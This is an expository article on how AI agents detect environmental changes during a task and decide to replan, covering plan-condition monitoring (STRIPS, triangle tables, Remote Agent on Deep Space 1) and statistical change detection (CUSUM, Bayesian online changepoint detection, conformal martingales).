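# When the environment changes mid-task: how AI agents detect a change and decide to replan

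## What a plan assumes, and how a change breaks it

In artificial intelligence, replanning means replacing the remaining steps of a plan while an agent is carrying it out. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, and a program in which a large language model calls software tools and reads what they return. The longer an agent works on a task, the more likely its surroundings are to change before it finishes. Several fields study how an agent should respond to such changes, including automated planning, statistics, robotics and, most recently, research on language-model agents, but they seldom use the same terms.

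Suppose a delivery robot must collect a parcel at a depot, cross a bridge and hand the parcel over at a clinic on the far bank. Ten minutes after it sets out, the city closes the bridge. The robot's plan is its intended sequence of remaining steps: drive to the depot, load, drive to the river, cross, drive to the clinic, hand over. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the robot might be in, including situations outside the plan, such as being at the mouth of the river tunnel with an empty cargo box. Language-model agents often work without a written plan, in which case the plan is implicit in their behaviour.

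The six steps deliver the parcel only if the bridge is open, the depot has the parcel, the battery lasts, the map matches the streets and somebody answers the clinic's door. Each of these is a plan assumption, a condition that must hold in the environment for the plan to succeed, and hardly anyone writes them all down. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, give the example of an agent that types commands at a computer terminal and saves its output in a folder called /workspace. The agent needs permission to write there, but nothing in the instructions guarantees it. To test for such a dependence, they make the condition false, run the old solution again, and keep the case only if the old solution fails and an adapted one succeeds.

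Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, argues that autonomous systems are vulnerable to change because of how engineers build them. Training on very large data sets works if the environment does not change in important ways and the agent's expertise stays accurate. His counterexample is a drone over the Amazon rainforest that performs well until a spider's web tangles a rotor, an updraft pulls it off course, or humid air causes intermittent shorts in its camera controller.

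### The task as a decision process

Researchers commonly model such a task as a Markov decision process. Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward for each state. A state might record the robot's location and whether it has the parcel. Driving onto the bridge might bring the robot to the far bank with probability 0.99 and leave it where it was with probability 0.01. Delivery earns a large reward, and every state before delivery has a small negative reward.

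An optimal policy picks, in every state, the action with the highest expected total reward. The value V of a state s under that policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ T(s′, s, a) · V(s′)

Here R is the reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, T is the probability of reaching s′ from s by action a, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The bridge affects this calculation only through T. With T at 0.99, the bridge route ranks above the longer tunnel route, and it will stay there until something changes the number the robot uses.

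The closure changes the true number and leaves the robot's copy alone. Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, study this case. The environment follows one set of transition probabilities, P₁, until a random step Γ, and another set, P₂, from then on:

Pₜ = P₁ if t < Γ, and Pₜ = P₂ if t ≥ Γ

The controller receives no signal of Γ and has to infer from the sequence of states alone that the rules have switched. At the river, the chance of a successful crossing has dropped from 0.99 to zero.

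Other parts of the problem can change too. Mud on the lens alters the robot's observations while the streets stay the same. A new bylaw may ban robots from a bridge that could still carry them, which removes a permitted action. The clinic may ask for the parcel to go to its other branch, which changes the goal. Singh and colleagues similarly sort their changes into perception, control, constraints and dynamics, but they hold the goal fixed so that one grader can score both the original task and the altered one. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, gives a broader list because he wants to describe whole physical worlds. It covers spatial fields such as water currents, categories of object, processes, and constraints, among which he counts both natural laws and agents' goals.

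How the bridge closure is classified depends partly on which variables the designer included in the state. If "bridge open" is one of them, the closure changes the state and leaves the transition probabilities as they were. If the designer left it out, the same closure shows up as a change in the probabilities. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 227 tool-using tasks for language models, defines each change as a trigger with a condition and an effect. When the state, time and place satisfy the condition, the effect alters the state or the set of available tools mid-run.

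These changes are a kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions engineers built or trained a system for and those it now meets. A familiar example, which Paudel discusses at length, is a robot that learns in a simulator and then does worse in the real world. A mid-task shift happens after the work has begun, when the robot has a half-finished plan, a parcel on board and less battery than it started with. The terminal tasks of Singh and colleagues fall between these two cases, because the altered condition is in place before the agent's first command, but the agent learns of it only by running into it.

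### Four explanations for one failed crossing

Suppose the robot reaches the river, tries to drive onto the bridge and fails. This may be ordinary noise. The robot's model gives each attempt a 1 in 100 chance of failure, so a single failure is no reason to doubt the model. But if attempts are independent, two failures in a row should happen once in 10,000 times and three in a row once in a million.

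It may also be a transient fault, which a retry can clear. For example, the bridge may have lifted for a boat and will be down again in five minutes. If the bridge is closed for repairs, the change is lasting, and retrying only drains the battery. Or the plan may already contain the instruction "if the barrier is down, take the tunnel". In that case the closure is a contingency, the plan still works, and the robot only needs to follow the branch.

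At the moment of failure, the robot's sensors may give the same reading in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, the robot needs the record of earlier attempts, a second source of information, or the text of the plan. The sensors may also be at fault. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "faux novelty" for a new observation that doesn't reflect anything new in the world, as when a transmission glitch corrupts the picture of a scene the agent has viewed before.

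Whether a fault counts as transient or lasting also depends on the deadline. Langley restricts his problem to changes that are "reasonably stable" because he is interested in long-term learning, not short-term adaptation. A robot in the middle of a delivery cannot use that criterion. It can wait out a one-hour closure if the clinic is open until evening, but it needs another route if the parcel holds a blood sample that spoils in forty minutes.

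Experimenters have reason to separate these pressures, because an agent that is good at ignoring noise may therefore be slow to accept a lasting change. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test environment for language-model agents that combines partial observability, noisy sensing, changing rules and drift in the agent's own state, and lets experimenters vary these disturbances systematically.

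### A change matters only relative to a plan

When a bridge closes, a robot that planned to cross it can no longer follow its plan, which assumed the bridge would be open. A robot that goes by tunnel can ignore the same closure because its plan doesn't depend on the bridge.

Boult and colleagues define a state of the world as novel if it is dissimilar enough from everything the agent has experienced, by a measure that depends on the task. They measure the harm from novelty separately, as regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action. They call a novelty with negligible regret "managed", whether or not the agent noticed it.

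They show that an agent's predictions can get worse without hurting its performance, using CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent simulates each push one step ahead and picks the better one, but never updates its simulation. When they made the real pushing force differ from the simulated one, the agent's predictions got worse as the mismatch grew, yet it kept the pole up just as well over a reasonable range of forces. Presumably the wrong simulation still ranked left and right correctly. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, because it changes which push is right. Once that force exceeded the agent's pushing force, the pole fell whatever the agent did. An alarm based on prediction error alone would therefore go off for some changes that don't require a new plan and for others that no new plan can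 fix.

In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. They object to defining it relative to an agent because two agents would then meet the same novelty only if they had identical past experience, which would make a fair comparison between agents impossible. Their R-transformations change the environment's dynamics, and their T-transformations change the process that generates starting situations and standards of performance.

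This point is serious for someone who writes tests but irrelevant to the robot at the river, which only has to determine whether its own route still works. The two views may also differ less in practice than the dispute suggests. Singh and colleagues derived their changes from the successful runs of one model, GPT-5.5, and then gave the altered tasks to seven models. Across their three sets of tasks, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs touched the changed component, and successful runs that bypassed it made up at most 2.7%. Different agents therefore seem to rely on much the same assumptions, at least when working at a computer terminal.

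### Would a good policy need to replan?

One objection from decision theory is that an agent needs to replan only if its policy is inadequate. A policy gives an action for every situation, so a robot with a good enough policy would reach the closed bridge, look up the action for "closed bridge" and carry on.

In principle the objection is right, because the state can include the condition of the bridge. The robot cannot see the bridge from the depot, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP the agent keeps a belief (a probability for each state it might be in), and the policy gives an action for each belief. A barrier in the camera image raises the probability of "closed", and the policy's action for the new belief is to turn towards the tunnel. A policy optimal over every possible world would react correctly to every observation in this way.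 In discussing their own method, Dahlin and colleagues concede that the full POMDP solution would allow for the change before it came and adjust continuously as the belief changed.

Planning for every way the assumptions could fail takes a lot of computation. Suppose a task has 100 steps and its plan rests on ten assumptions, each of which may fail at any step or not at all. Each assumption then has 101 possible histories, and the ten together have 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰. Paudel notes that value iteration, a standard method for solving ordinary Markov decision processes, becomes intractable for partially observable ones (POMDPs) even when the state space is small.

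Dahlin and colleagues reduce the computation by computing just two optimal controllers, one for the old conditions and one for the new, and switching once when they detect the change. If the system settles quickly under each controller, the loss compared with a controller that observes the change directly is roughly the sum of two terms. The first is the number of steps by which the switch comes too early, times the added loss per step from running the new controller in the old conditions. The second is the number of steps by which it comes too late, times the added loss per step from running the old controller in the new conditions. In their simulations, the method performed almost as well as the controller that could observe the change. But it requires knowing the probabilities for both conditions in advance, and it assumes the environment never switches back. A robot whose map lacks the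 tunnel has no second controller to switch to, so it has to replan by making one.

More computing power would not remove the difficulty, because a policy can be optimal only over the worlds that its designer listed. Boult and colleagues argue that any enumerable set of worlds and transformations is by definition a closed world, so there can always be a change outside it. The robot also can't simply learn a new policy by trial and error, because it has only one parcel and one battery. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) points out that agents that learn without a model of their environment need many interactions.

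Real agents replan because they plan with incomplete models and limited computation. The objection still holds for the few changes a designer can foresee. In those cases, planning for several possible worlds in advance may save the robot from stopping to replan at the barrier.

### From evidence to recovery

To deliver the parcel after the bridge closes, the agent must encounter evidence of the change, notice it, diagnose which assumption has failed and why, decide whether to change course, revise the plan, and verify the result. Most accounts include some of these steps. Langley asks for monitoring, diagnostic and repair elements. Singh and colleagues label each turn of a run by whether the agent has interacted with the change, observed it, recognised it, diagnosed it or revised its strategy. Neither scheme treats the decision as a separate stage, but it should be one, because a correct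 diagnosis can be a good reason to keep the current plan.

Any of the six can fail while the others work. Suppose the city immediately posts the closure on its traffic feed. A robot that never queries the feed keeps driving towards the river, and even excellent diagnostic software can't help it, because no evidence has arrived. Looking for evidence is a separate skill, and *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a benchmark whose hidden rules drift, reports that current language-model agents remain limited at it.

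At the river, the robot does receive the evidence. The barrier is visible in the camera image, but the control program checks the image only for moving traffic, so the robot repeatedly edges forward and halts. Hui and colleagues found a related error in the failed runs of language models and named it stale-state execution.

A better robot detects the barrier but mistakes it for a parked lorry, so it plans a path around it and runs into the rest of the barrier. Detecting a change doesn't guarantee the right response in real systems either. Using a language model as judge, Singh and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

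An agent can diagnose a change correctly and still respond badly. For example, a robot might correctly determine that a bridge has lifted for a boat and will be down in five minutes, but take a forty-minute detour anyway. If the bridge is instead shut for repairs, the detour is the right choice, but the robot might plan a route through a tunnel with only enough battery for half the distance.

Verification comes last and is easy to leave out. The robot goes through the tunnel, leaves the parcel outside a building that the clinic vacated last year, and reports a delivery. It has carried out every step of the new plan, but the clinic hasn't received the parcel. Hui and colleagues list missing verification after a change of plan as one of three recurring errors in their failed runs, along with stale-state execution and misdiagnosis.

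## Checking a plan's conditions during execution

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal. It needs a description of every action, and a robot can reuse those descriptions to check the plan while carrying it out. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute used them for both planning and checking, with a planner called STRIPS.

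In STRIPS, each action has preconditions and effects. The preconditions must be true before the robot can take the action. The effects are an add list of facts that the action makes true and a delete list of facts that it makes false. For the delivery robot, the preconditions for crossing the bridge are "robot on near bank" and "bridge open". Crossing adds "robot on far bank" and deletes "robot on near bank". Any fact on neither list stays as it was.

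### Working backwards from the goal

The simplest check is to test each action's preconditions just before doing it. Suppose the city closes the bridge while the robot is driving to the depot. The next action, loading the parcel, requires only that the robot and the parcel be at the depot. So the robot loads the parcel, drives to the river, and discovers the closure only when it tests "bridge open" there.

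Goal regression finds the problem earlier. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, define the regression of a condition through an action as a condition that holds before the action if and only if the original condition holds after it. This is easy to calculate for STRIPS actions when the condition is a single fact. If the action adds the fact, nothing is required beforehand. If the action deletes the fact, the regression is false, because the fact cannot hold afterwards. Otherwise, the fact must already be true.

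For a whole plan, the calculation starts at the goal and moves back one action at a time, picking up preconditions on the way:

Gᵢ = Pre(aᵢ) ∧ R(Gᵢ₊₁, aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the i-th action, and Pre(aᵢ) is its preconditions. Gᵢ is everything that must hold before step i for the rest of the plan to work, and R(Gᵢ₊₁, aᵢ) is the regression of the next step's condition through aᵢ. After the last step, G is the goal.

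The goal of the delivery is "clinic has parcel". Handing over the parcel adds that fact, so the preconditions of handing over replace it: the robot is at the clinic, the parcel is on board and somebody is at the door. Driving to the clinic adds "robot at clinic", so "robot on far bank" replaces that. Continuing back to the start of the plan gives the right-hand column below.

| Next step | Its own preconditions | Everything that must hold now |
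|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to depot | robot at base | robot at base, parcel at depot, bridge open, clinic staffed |
| 2. Load | robot at depot, parcel at depot | robot at depot, parcel at depot, bridge open, clinic staffed |
| 3. Drive to river | robot at depot | robot at depot, parcel on board, bridge open, clinic staffed |
| 4. Cross | robot on near bank, bridge open | robot on near bank, parcel on board, bridge open, clinic staffed |
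| 5. Drive to clinic | robot on far bank | robot on far bank, parcel on board, clinic staffed |
| 6. Hand over | robot at clinic, parcel on board, clinic staffed | robot at clinic, parcel on board, clinic staffed |

"Bridge open" is in the right-hand column from the first step to the fourth. If the robot receives the city's closure notice on the way to the depot, the check fails at once and the robot can plan a tunnel route from there. After the robot crosses the bridge, the condition is no longer in the column, so a later closure doesn't make the check fail.

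Fritz and McIlraith prove that a monitor using these conditions continues the plan exactly when the rest of it is still valid. The proof holds relative to the action descriptions, and in STRIPS only the robot's own actions change the world. This is a problem for "clinic staffed", which can change without the robot doing anything. The table requires somebody at the door when the robot leaves its base, so if the robot sets out at eight and the receptionist arrives at nine, the check rejects a plan that would have worked. It does the same if a bridge lifts for five minutes while the robot is still at the depot.

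One remedy is to write the monitored conditions in a language that can express time, such as temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". A designer could then require that the bridge come down within ten minutes of lifting. Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008) use temporal logic this way in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, with one description of the domain for both planning and monitoring.

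### Triangle tables

Fikes and colleagues stored their conditions in a triangle table, which sorts the facts each action needs by where they come from. Here is the table for the last three steps of the delivery, starting with the robot at the river and the parcel on board. (The original format also held facts that no later action needed, with a mark on those that one did.)

| Row | True at the start | Added by crossing | Added by driving | Added by handing over |
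|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross | robot on near bank, bridge open | | | |
| 2. Drive to clinic | | robot on far bank | | |
| 3. Hand over | parcel on board, clinic staffed | | robot at clinic | |
| 4. Goal | | | | clinic has parcel |

The regressed condition for a step appears in this table as a rectangle, which Fikes and colleagues call a kernel. Kernel 2 spans row 2 through the bottom row and the left-hand column through the "added by crossing" column. It contains "robot on far bank", "parcel on board" and "clinic staffed", the same facts as line 5 of the earlier table. It leaves out "robot at clinic" because the drive will make that true.

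A second program, PLANEX, supervised the robot. After every action, it searched for the highest-numbered kernel whose facts were all true, starting from the goal row. If the goal was true, it stopped. If another kernel was true, it executed that kernel's action. If no kernel was true, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

This loop lets a robot take advantage of luck. If a repair crew carries the delivery robot over the river on a truck, kernel 2 becomes true and the robot drives straight to the clinic. If its wheels slip and it stays on the near bank, kernel 1 is the highest true kernel, so the robot tries to cross again. But the rule doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a robot whose stored facts still include "bridge open" would keep trying.

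Fikes and colleagues made plans more flexible by replacing particular objects with variables. In one imaginary example, the robot plans to push a box under a window and climb on it, but finds a different box already there. PLANEX assigns the new box to the variable and continues from there. In another example, the robot finds the door to its target room locked. PLANEX may be able to take it through a fourth room instead by repeating part of the plan with different values for the variables.

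They had considered making a fresh plan after every step but rejected it as too slow. The robot's world had seven rooms, eight doors and a few boxes, and without help from stored plans STRIPS took between 3 and 14 minutes on each of the four test problems it could solve. Computers have become vastly faster since then, but some tasks now leave less time for planning. Fritz and McIlraith had in mind robot football, where the players typically observe the game ten times a second and must decide each time whether to replan.

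### When a valid plan stops being the best one

Suppose the bridge route takes 30 minutes and the tunnel route 45, so the robot chooses the bridge. Then the city opens a second lane in the tunnel and cuts that route to 20 minutes. Every condition in the robot's table still holds, because none of them involves the tunnel, so the plan remains valid even though it is no longer the best.

To catch such cases, Fritz and McIlraith keep information that a planner normally discards. Their planner uses A* search, which ranks partial plans by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. When the search ends, some alternatives remain unexplored because they scored no better than the chosen plan. For each, the planner stores two regressed formulas, one for its score and one for its preconditions, both written in terms of the facts at the current step. It also stores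 the alternatives it found impossible, since a change may make them possible.

When an observation differs from the prediction, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that mention a changed fact. The current plan is still optimal unless a feasible alternative now beats it, in which case the monitor calls the planner. Fritz and McIlraith illustrate this with a shopper who must choose between a nearby market and a cheaper one farther away. The monitor ignores a price change at a market the planner never considered, because no formula mentions it. The formulas do mention the shopping list, and a longer list may make the cheaper market the better choice.

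They tested the method on 2,574 altered versions of shopping problems of this kind, changing one fact or number at a time. The monitor confirmed the current plan as optimal in 1,785 cases and found it invalid in 105. It called for replanning in the remaining 684, and in 340 of those the planner found that the old plan was still the best. These unnecessary calls happen because an unfinished alternative's score is optimistic. The alternative may look better than the current plan, and only more planning can show whether it is. Even so, an agent that replanned after every discrepancy would have replanned unnecessarily in 2,125 cases, or 83%.

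The check was on average 209 times as fast as replanning from scratch, and slower in only 8 cases. That comparison somewhat favours the check, since repairing the old plan might also have been faster than replanning from scratch. The changes were also artificial, and in a real environment several relevant facts may change at once.

A different approach is to evaluate the agent's actions. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) estimates the distance to the goal after each observed action and checks whether the action brings the agent nearer to its landmarks, the states it must pass through to reach the goal. An action that neither reduces the estimated distance nor brings the agent nearer to a landmark is probably not part of an optimal plan. This method needs no stored list of alternatives, but it can detect a suboptimal action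 only after the agent has taken it.

### When the goal should change

All these methods keep the goal fixed, but sometimes the cause of a surprise is a reason to drop the goal. Suppose the delivery robot finds no parcel at the depot because the clinic's own van collected it an hour ago. A replanner might search every other depot in the city, when the robot should go home.

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) proposes a framework for agents that reason about their goals. The agent predicts the state that each action should produce and compares it with what it observes. If the two differ, the agent looks for an explanation, which may lead it to adopt a new goal that it then has to rank against its existing ones. The paper reports that its agent, ARTUE, performed well in scenarios from a Navy training simulation and that each component (planning,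 explanation and goal management) contributed.

The explanation step is ARTUE's main addition, because the right goal depends on why the shelf is empty. The case for a separate component that chooses goals is less clear, since a planner could weigh parcels delivered, time and battery in a single score and turn for home without changing its goal. Somebody also has to write the rules that connect explanations with new goals, so ARTUE depends on its designers' foresight much as PLANEX did.

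### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA used a program of this family to run its Deep Space 1 spacecraft. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) is the developers' account. Ground controllers sent the spacecraft a few goals, such as taking navigation pictures of asteroids and running the ion engine for up to twelve hours, and the onboard software worked out the commands.

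Remote Agent had three parts. A planner scheduled tasks according to written constraints. For example, the engine could thrust only if the spacecraft pointed in a constant direction, 2,416 watts were available, and there was a standby period immediately before and after. An executive broke the tasks down into commands and ran them. A diagnosis program, Livingstone, monitored the commands and used a model of the hardware to predict the resulting sensor readings. The model covered the ion engine, 12 power switches with their sensors, 8 thruster valves and 6 terminals on the data bus, among other parts.

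When the executive turned on the camera, for instance, the switch sensor and the current sensor should both have indicated "on". If the readings differed from the prediction, Livingstone searched for the most likely set of component failures that would explain them. The model treated sensors as parts that could fail, so a broken sensor was one possible explanation. Livingstone then proposed a repair, such as resetting a device or repeating a command. The planner had left slack in the schedule, so the executive could often make the repair without disrupting the plan. If no repairs were left, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan, which took the planner 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

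A suitable fault was unlikely to occur during the few days of the test, so the team simulated faults by feeding in false readings. In the first run, which began on 17 May, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The executive tried to turn it off and failed, and the planner produced a new plan with the camera left on. A second run that Friday included three more simulated faults. According to SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space*, Remote Agent reactivated a failed electronics unit and correctly traced a bad reading to a sensor rather than the device it measured. The last fault was a thruster valve stuck closed. For this, the team's design called for changing the attitude-control mode, a change that works whichever of the two suspect valves has failed.

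The unplanned faults are more instructive. On the morning of 18 May, the engine did not shut down when it should have, because two threads of the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. This had never happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Ground staff noticed the problem in the telemetry and stopped the experiment. The team wrote a fix and designed a new six-hour test overnight. The project accepted the test but declined to upload the fix because it hadn't been tested enough. During the second run, a sensor message about the engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent. Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state then became inaccurate, though by luck this did no harm.

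Bernard and colleagues count all the objectives as met, an estimated 70% of them before the deadlock, and JPL reported the same result publicly in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). That is a fair assessment of a first flight, but the team had chosen the simulated faults in advance and had models that covered them. The two real faults were in the software and its message channel, and Livingstone had no model of either to compare with events.

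### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Writing down a plan's conditions is hard even for expert engineers with years to do it, as Remote Agent's development showed. The planner alone accounted for 233 problem reports during development, and about 45% of them concerned its model of the spacecraft. Planner tests had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. Bernard and colleagues also found unexpected interactions between parts of the model that different people may have built on conflicting, unstated assumptions.

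Regression moves conditions from later steps to earlier ones, but it cannot add a precondition that was left out of an action's description. If "robot lighter than the weight limit" is missing from the preconditions for crossing the bridge, no line of the table will contain it. The robot would then discover a new weight limit only when it reached the barrier or was already on the bridge.

A written condition is useful only if the robot checks it, and checking takes time. Suppose reading the traffic feed at the depot takes one minute. If the bridge is closed, a robot that finds out at the depot loses 15 minutes by taking the tunnel, while one that finds out at the river loses 40. Checking at the depot therefore saves 25 minutes whenever the bridge is closed, so it is worth doing if the chance of a closure exceeds 4%.

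*Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* treats this choice as a POMDP. The calculation needs a model of the monitoring process, the probability that each precondition will fail, the penalty for attempting an action whose precondition has failed, and the value of the best alternative plan at each point. Regression shortens the list of conditions to check, a use that Fritz and McIlraith also suggest for their stored formulas. The probabilities are harder to estimate. A city may know how often it closes a bridge, but the Remote Agent team had thousands of trouble-free ground runs from which to estimate the chance of that deadlock, and it happened within a day of the experiment's start.

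Checking a plan's conditions is even harder for language-model agents. Their tools usually come with a description of what each one does and what inputs it takes, but seldom with complete lists of preconditions and effects. The agent may write "save the results, then run the tests" without mentioning that the test program must be installed. Without this information, regression can't work out which conditions the plan depends on.

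Researchers can recover some of these assumptions from successful runs, as Singh and colleagues did with their terminal tasks. Regression is also now used in machine learning. A blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, presents work for the AAAI 2026 conference that learns policies for planning problems by combining regression with the replacement of objects by variables. It claims better results than the current state of the art. A rule learned this way includes its conditions, but regression still requires a formal description of each action.

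A developer could ask a language-model agent to list the assumptions behind each step of its plan. Some would be easy to test. For example, one short command shows whether the test program is installed, and checking this first could avoid an hour of wasted work. However, the list would lack the guarantee that Fritz and McIlraith prove, because the model might leave out the assumption that fails.

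## Detecting a change from a stream of observations

One observation can show whether a bridge is open, but many plan assumptions are about rates. Suppose a language-model agent fills in customer addresses by calling a lookup tool. The tool has always failed on about 5% of calls, and the plan allows for a few retries. Halfway through the job, the provider moves the tool to an overloaded server and the failure rate rises to 30%. Any single failure could still have happened at the old rate, so the agent has to judge from the whole run of results.

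Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. One early method, the Shewhart chart of industrial quality control, raises an alarm whenever a single observation looks unlikely enough. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that the chart doesn't use earlier observations. With the lookup tool, it could raise an alarm only at every failure or at none.

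### The CUSUM detector

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence. His method, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), scores each observation x by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

Here f₀(x) is the probability of x under the old conditions and f₁(x) its probability under the new ones. A failure is six times as likely at a 30% failure rate as at 5%, so each failure scores log 6, or 1.79. A success is 0.74 times as likely (0.70 divided by 0.95), so it scores −0.31.

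While the old rate holds, a plain running total of these scores falls by about 0.20 per call. After 100 normal calls it would stand near −20, and the failures after a change would first have to make up that deficit. CUSUM avoids this by never letting the total drop below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓ(xₜ)), with W₀ = 0

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. If the next five calls fail, succeed, succeed, fail and fail, W goes from 0 to 1.79, 1.49, 1.18, 2.97 and then 4.76. The most likely time of the change is the last time W was zero, so after an alarm the agent knows roughly which results to recheck.

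### False alarms and delay

The threshold controls how often the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. This rate is easier to bound if we multiply likelihood ratios instead of adding their logarithms, so that each failure multiplies the score by 6 and each success by 0.74. At the old failure rate, the average factor is exactly 1 (0.05 × 6 plus 0.95 × 0.70/0.95). A score that starts at 1 keeps an expected value of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches eʰ is at most 1 in eʰ. CUSUM in effect starts a new score at every step, so the chance of a false alarm within m steps is at most m/eʰ. A similar argument shows that the mean time to a false alarm is at least eʰ.

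After the change, W climbs at an average rate equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions:

D = Σ f₁(x) · log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

For the lookup tool, D is 0.3 × 1.79 − 0.7 × 0.31, or about 0.32 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The detection delay, the number of steps between the change and the alarm, is roughly h/D. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) reports that CUSUM's mean time to false alarm grows like eʰ and that its delay approaches h/D for large h.

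Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that this trade-off is the best possible in the limit of rare false alarms, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. He measured delay in the worst case, over every possible time of change and every possible history before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes Pollak's milder measure, which takes the worst case only over the time of change. CUSUM is also optimal in the limit by that measure. A better calculation on the same observations therefore won't detect changes much faster at the same false-alarm rate. Much faster detection requires more informative observations.

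Here are two thresholds for the lookup tool. Counting every possible sequence of 15 results gives the last two columns.

| Threshold h | Guaranteed mean time to a false alarm | Approximate delay | Chance of an alarm within 15 calls, if the rate is 30% from the start | Chance of a false alarm within 15 calls, if it stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 1,000 calls | 21 calls | 37% | 0.03% |
| 4.6 | 100 calls | 14 calls | 68% | 0.9% |

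A 15-step task will often end before the stricter detector raises an alarm, even if the tool degraded before the first call. The looser detector is much more likely to catch the change in time, and it raises a false alarm in fewer than 1% of unaffected tasks, although the guarantee would permit up to 15%. For short tasks, the chance of a false alarm is therefore worth calculating directly. A long average time to a false alarm can also hide a high risk of early ones. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) note in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a detector may often raise a false alarm early and still have a long average, if it runs for long enough the rest of the time.

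Large changes are easier to detect. If the lookup tool stops working altogether, four failures in a row multiply the score by 1,296 and set off even the stricter alarm. Small changes take much longer to detect. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the mean of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the rise 60 observations later. Lowering the threshold to 1 produces a false alarm at observation 112. Which threshold is better depends on what the agent loses by acting on an alarm, which the later section on deciding whether to replan covers.

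### When the new behaviour is unknown

CUSUM requires the distributions of observations before and after a change. An agent may have a record of how a tool used to behave, but it can't know in advance whether the tool's failure rate will rise to 30% or 80%.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid the problem by estimating how long ago the last change happened. They call this time the run length. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them after each observation:

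1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new observation is, given only the data since that run began.
2. Multiply the run length's probability by the result.
3. Move a share 1 − H of the product to the next longer run length, and a share H to run length zero.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

H is the hazard, the chance of a change at any given step. If changes happen once every 100 steps on average, H is 0.01.

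Suppose the lookup tool has failed twice in 40 calls, and the agent is sure that nothing changed during them. It considers every failure rate equally likely after a change. The next three calls fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a recent change is about 7% after the first failure, 36% after the second and 79% after the third. The agent can also predict the next call by averaging the forecasts for all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. This gives it a usable estimate of the new failure rate before it is certain that the rate has changed.

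Each update takes more computation as the data grow, but dropping very unlikely run lengths keeps the average computation per update roughly constant. Adams and MacKay mention robots as an application, since a door may now be closed or somebody may have moved the furniture. They tested the algorithm on measurements from an oil well, three years of Dow Jones returns and a century of coal-mine disasters. The drops in run length matched visible jumps in the well data, but Adams and MacKay report no false-alarm rates or detection delays. The method depends on its assumed hazard and on the range of new conditions the designer considers possible.

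Conformal test martingales need no model of the data's distribution before or after the change. For each observation, the detector calculates a strangeness score, such as the distance to the nearest earlier observation. It then calculates a p-value, the share of scores so far that are higher, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering is equally likely, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a change, strange observations become common, so low p-values do too.

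The detector accumulates this evidence like a gambler's winnings. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a bet that multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε at −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If the p-values are uniform, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the running total is a martingale. The chance that it ever grows a hundredfold is then at most 1%, however long the stream. CUSUM has no such guarantee, because it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

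This protection delays detection. The bet can multiply the total by at most 1.5 per observation, so a hundredfold gain takes at least 12 observations, however obvious the change. A long period without a change lengthens the delay, because the total usually shrinks during that period and then has to recover. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the standard method's delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

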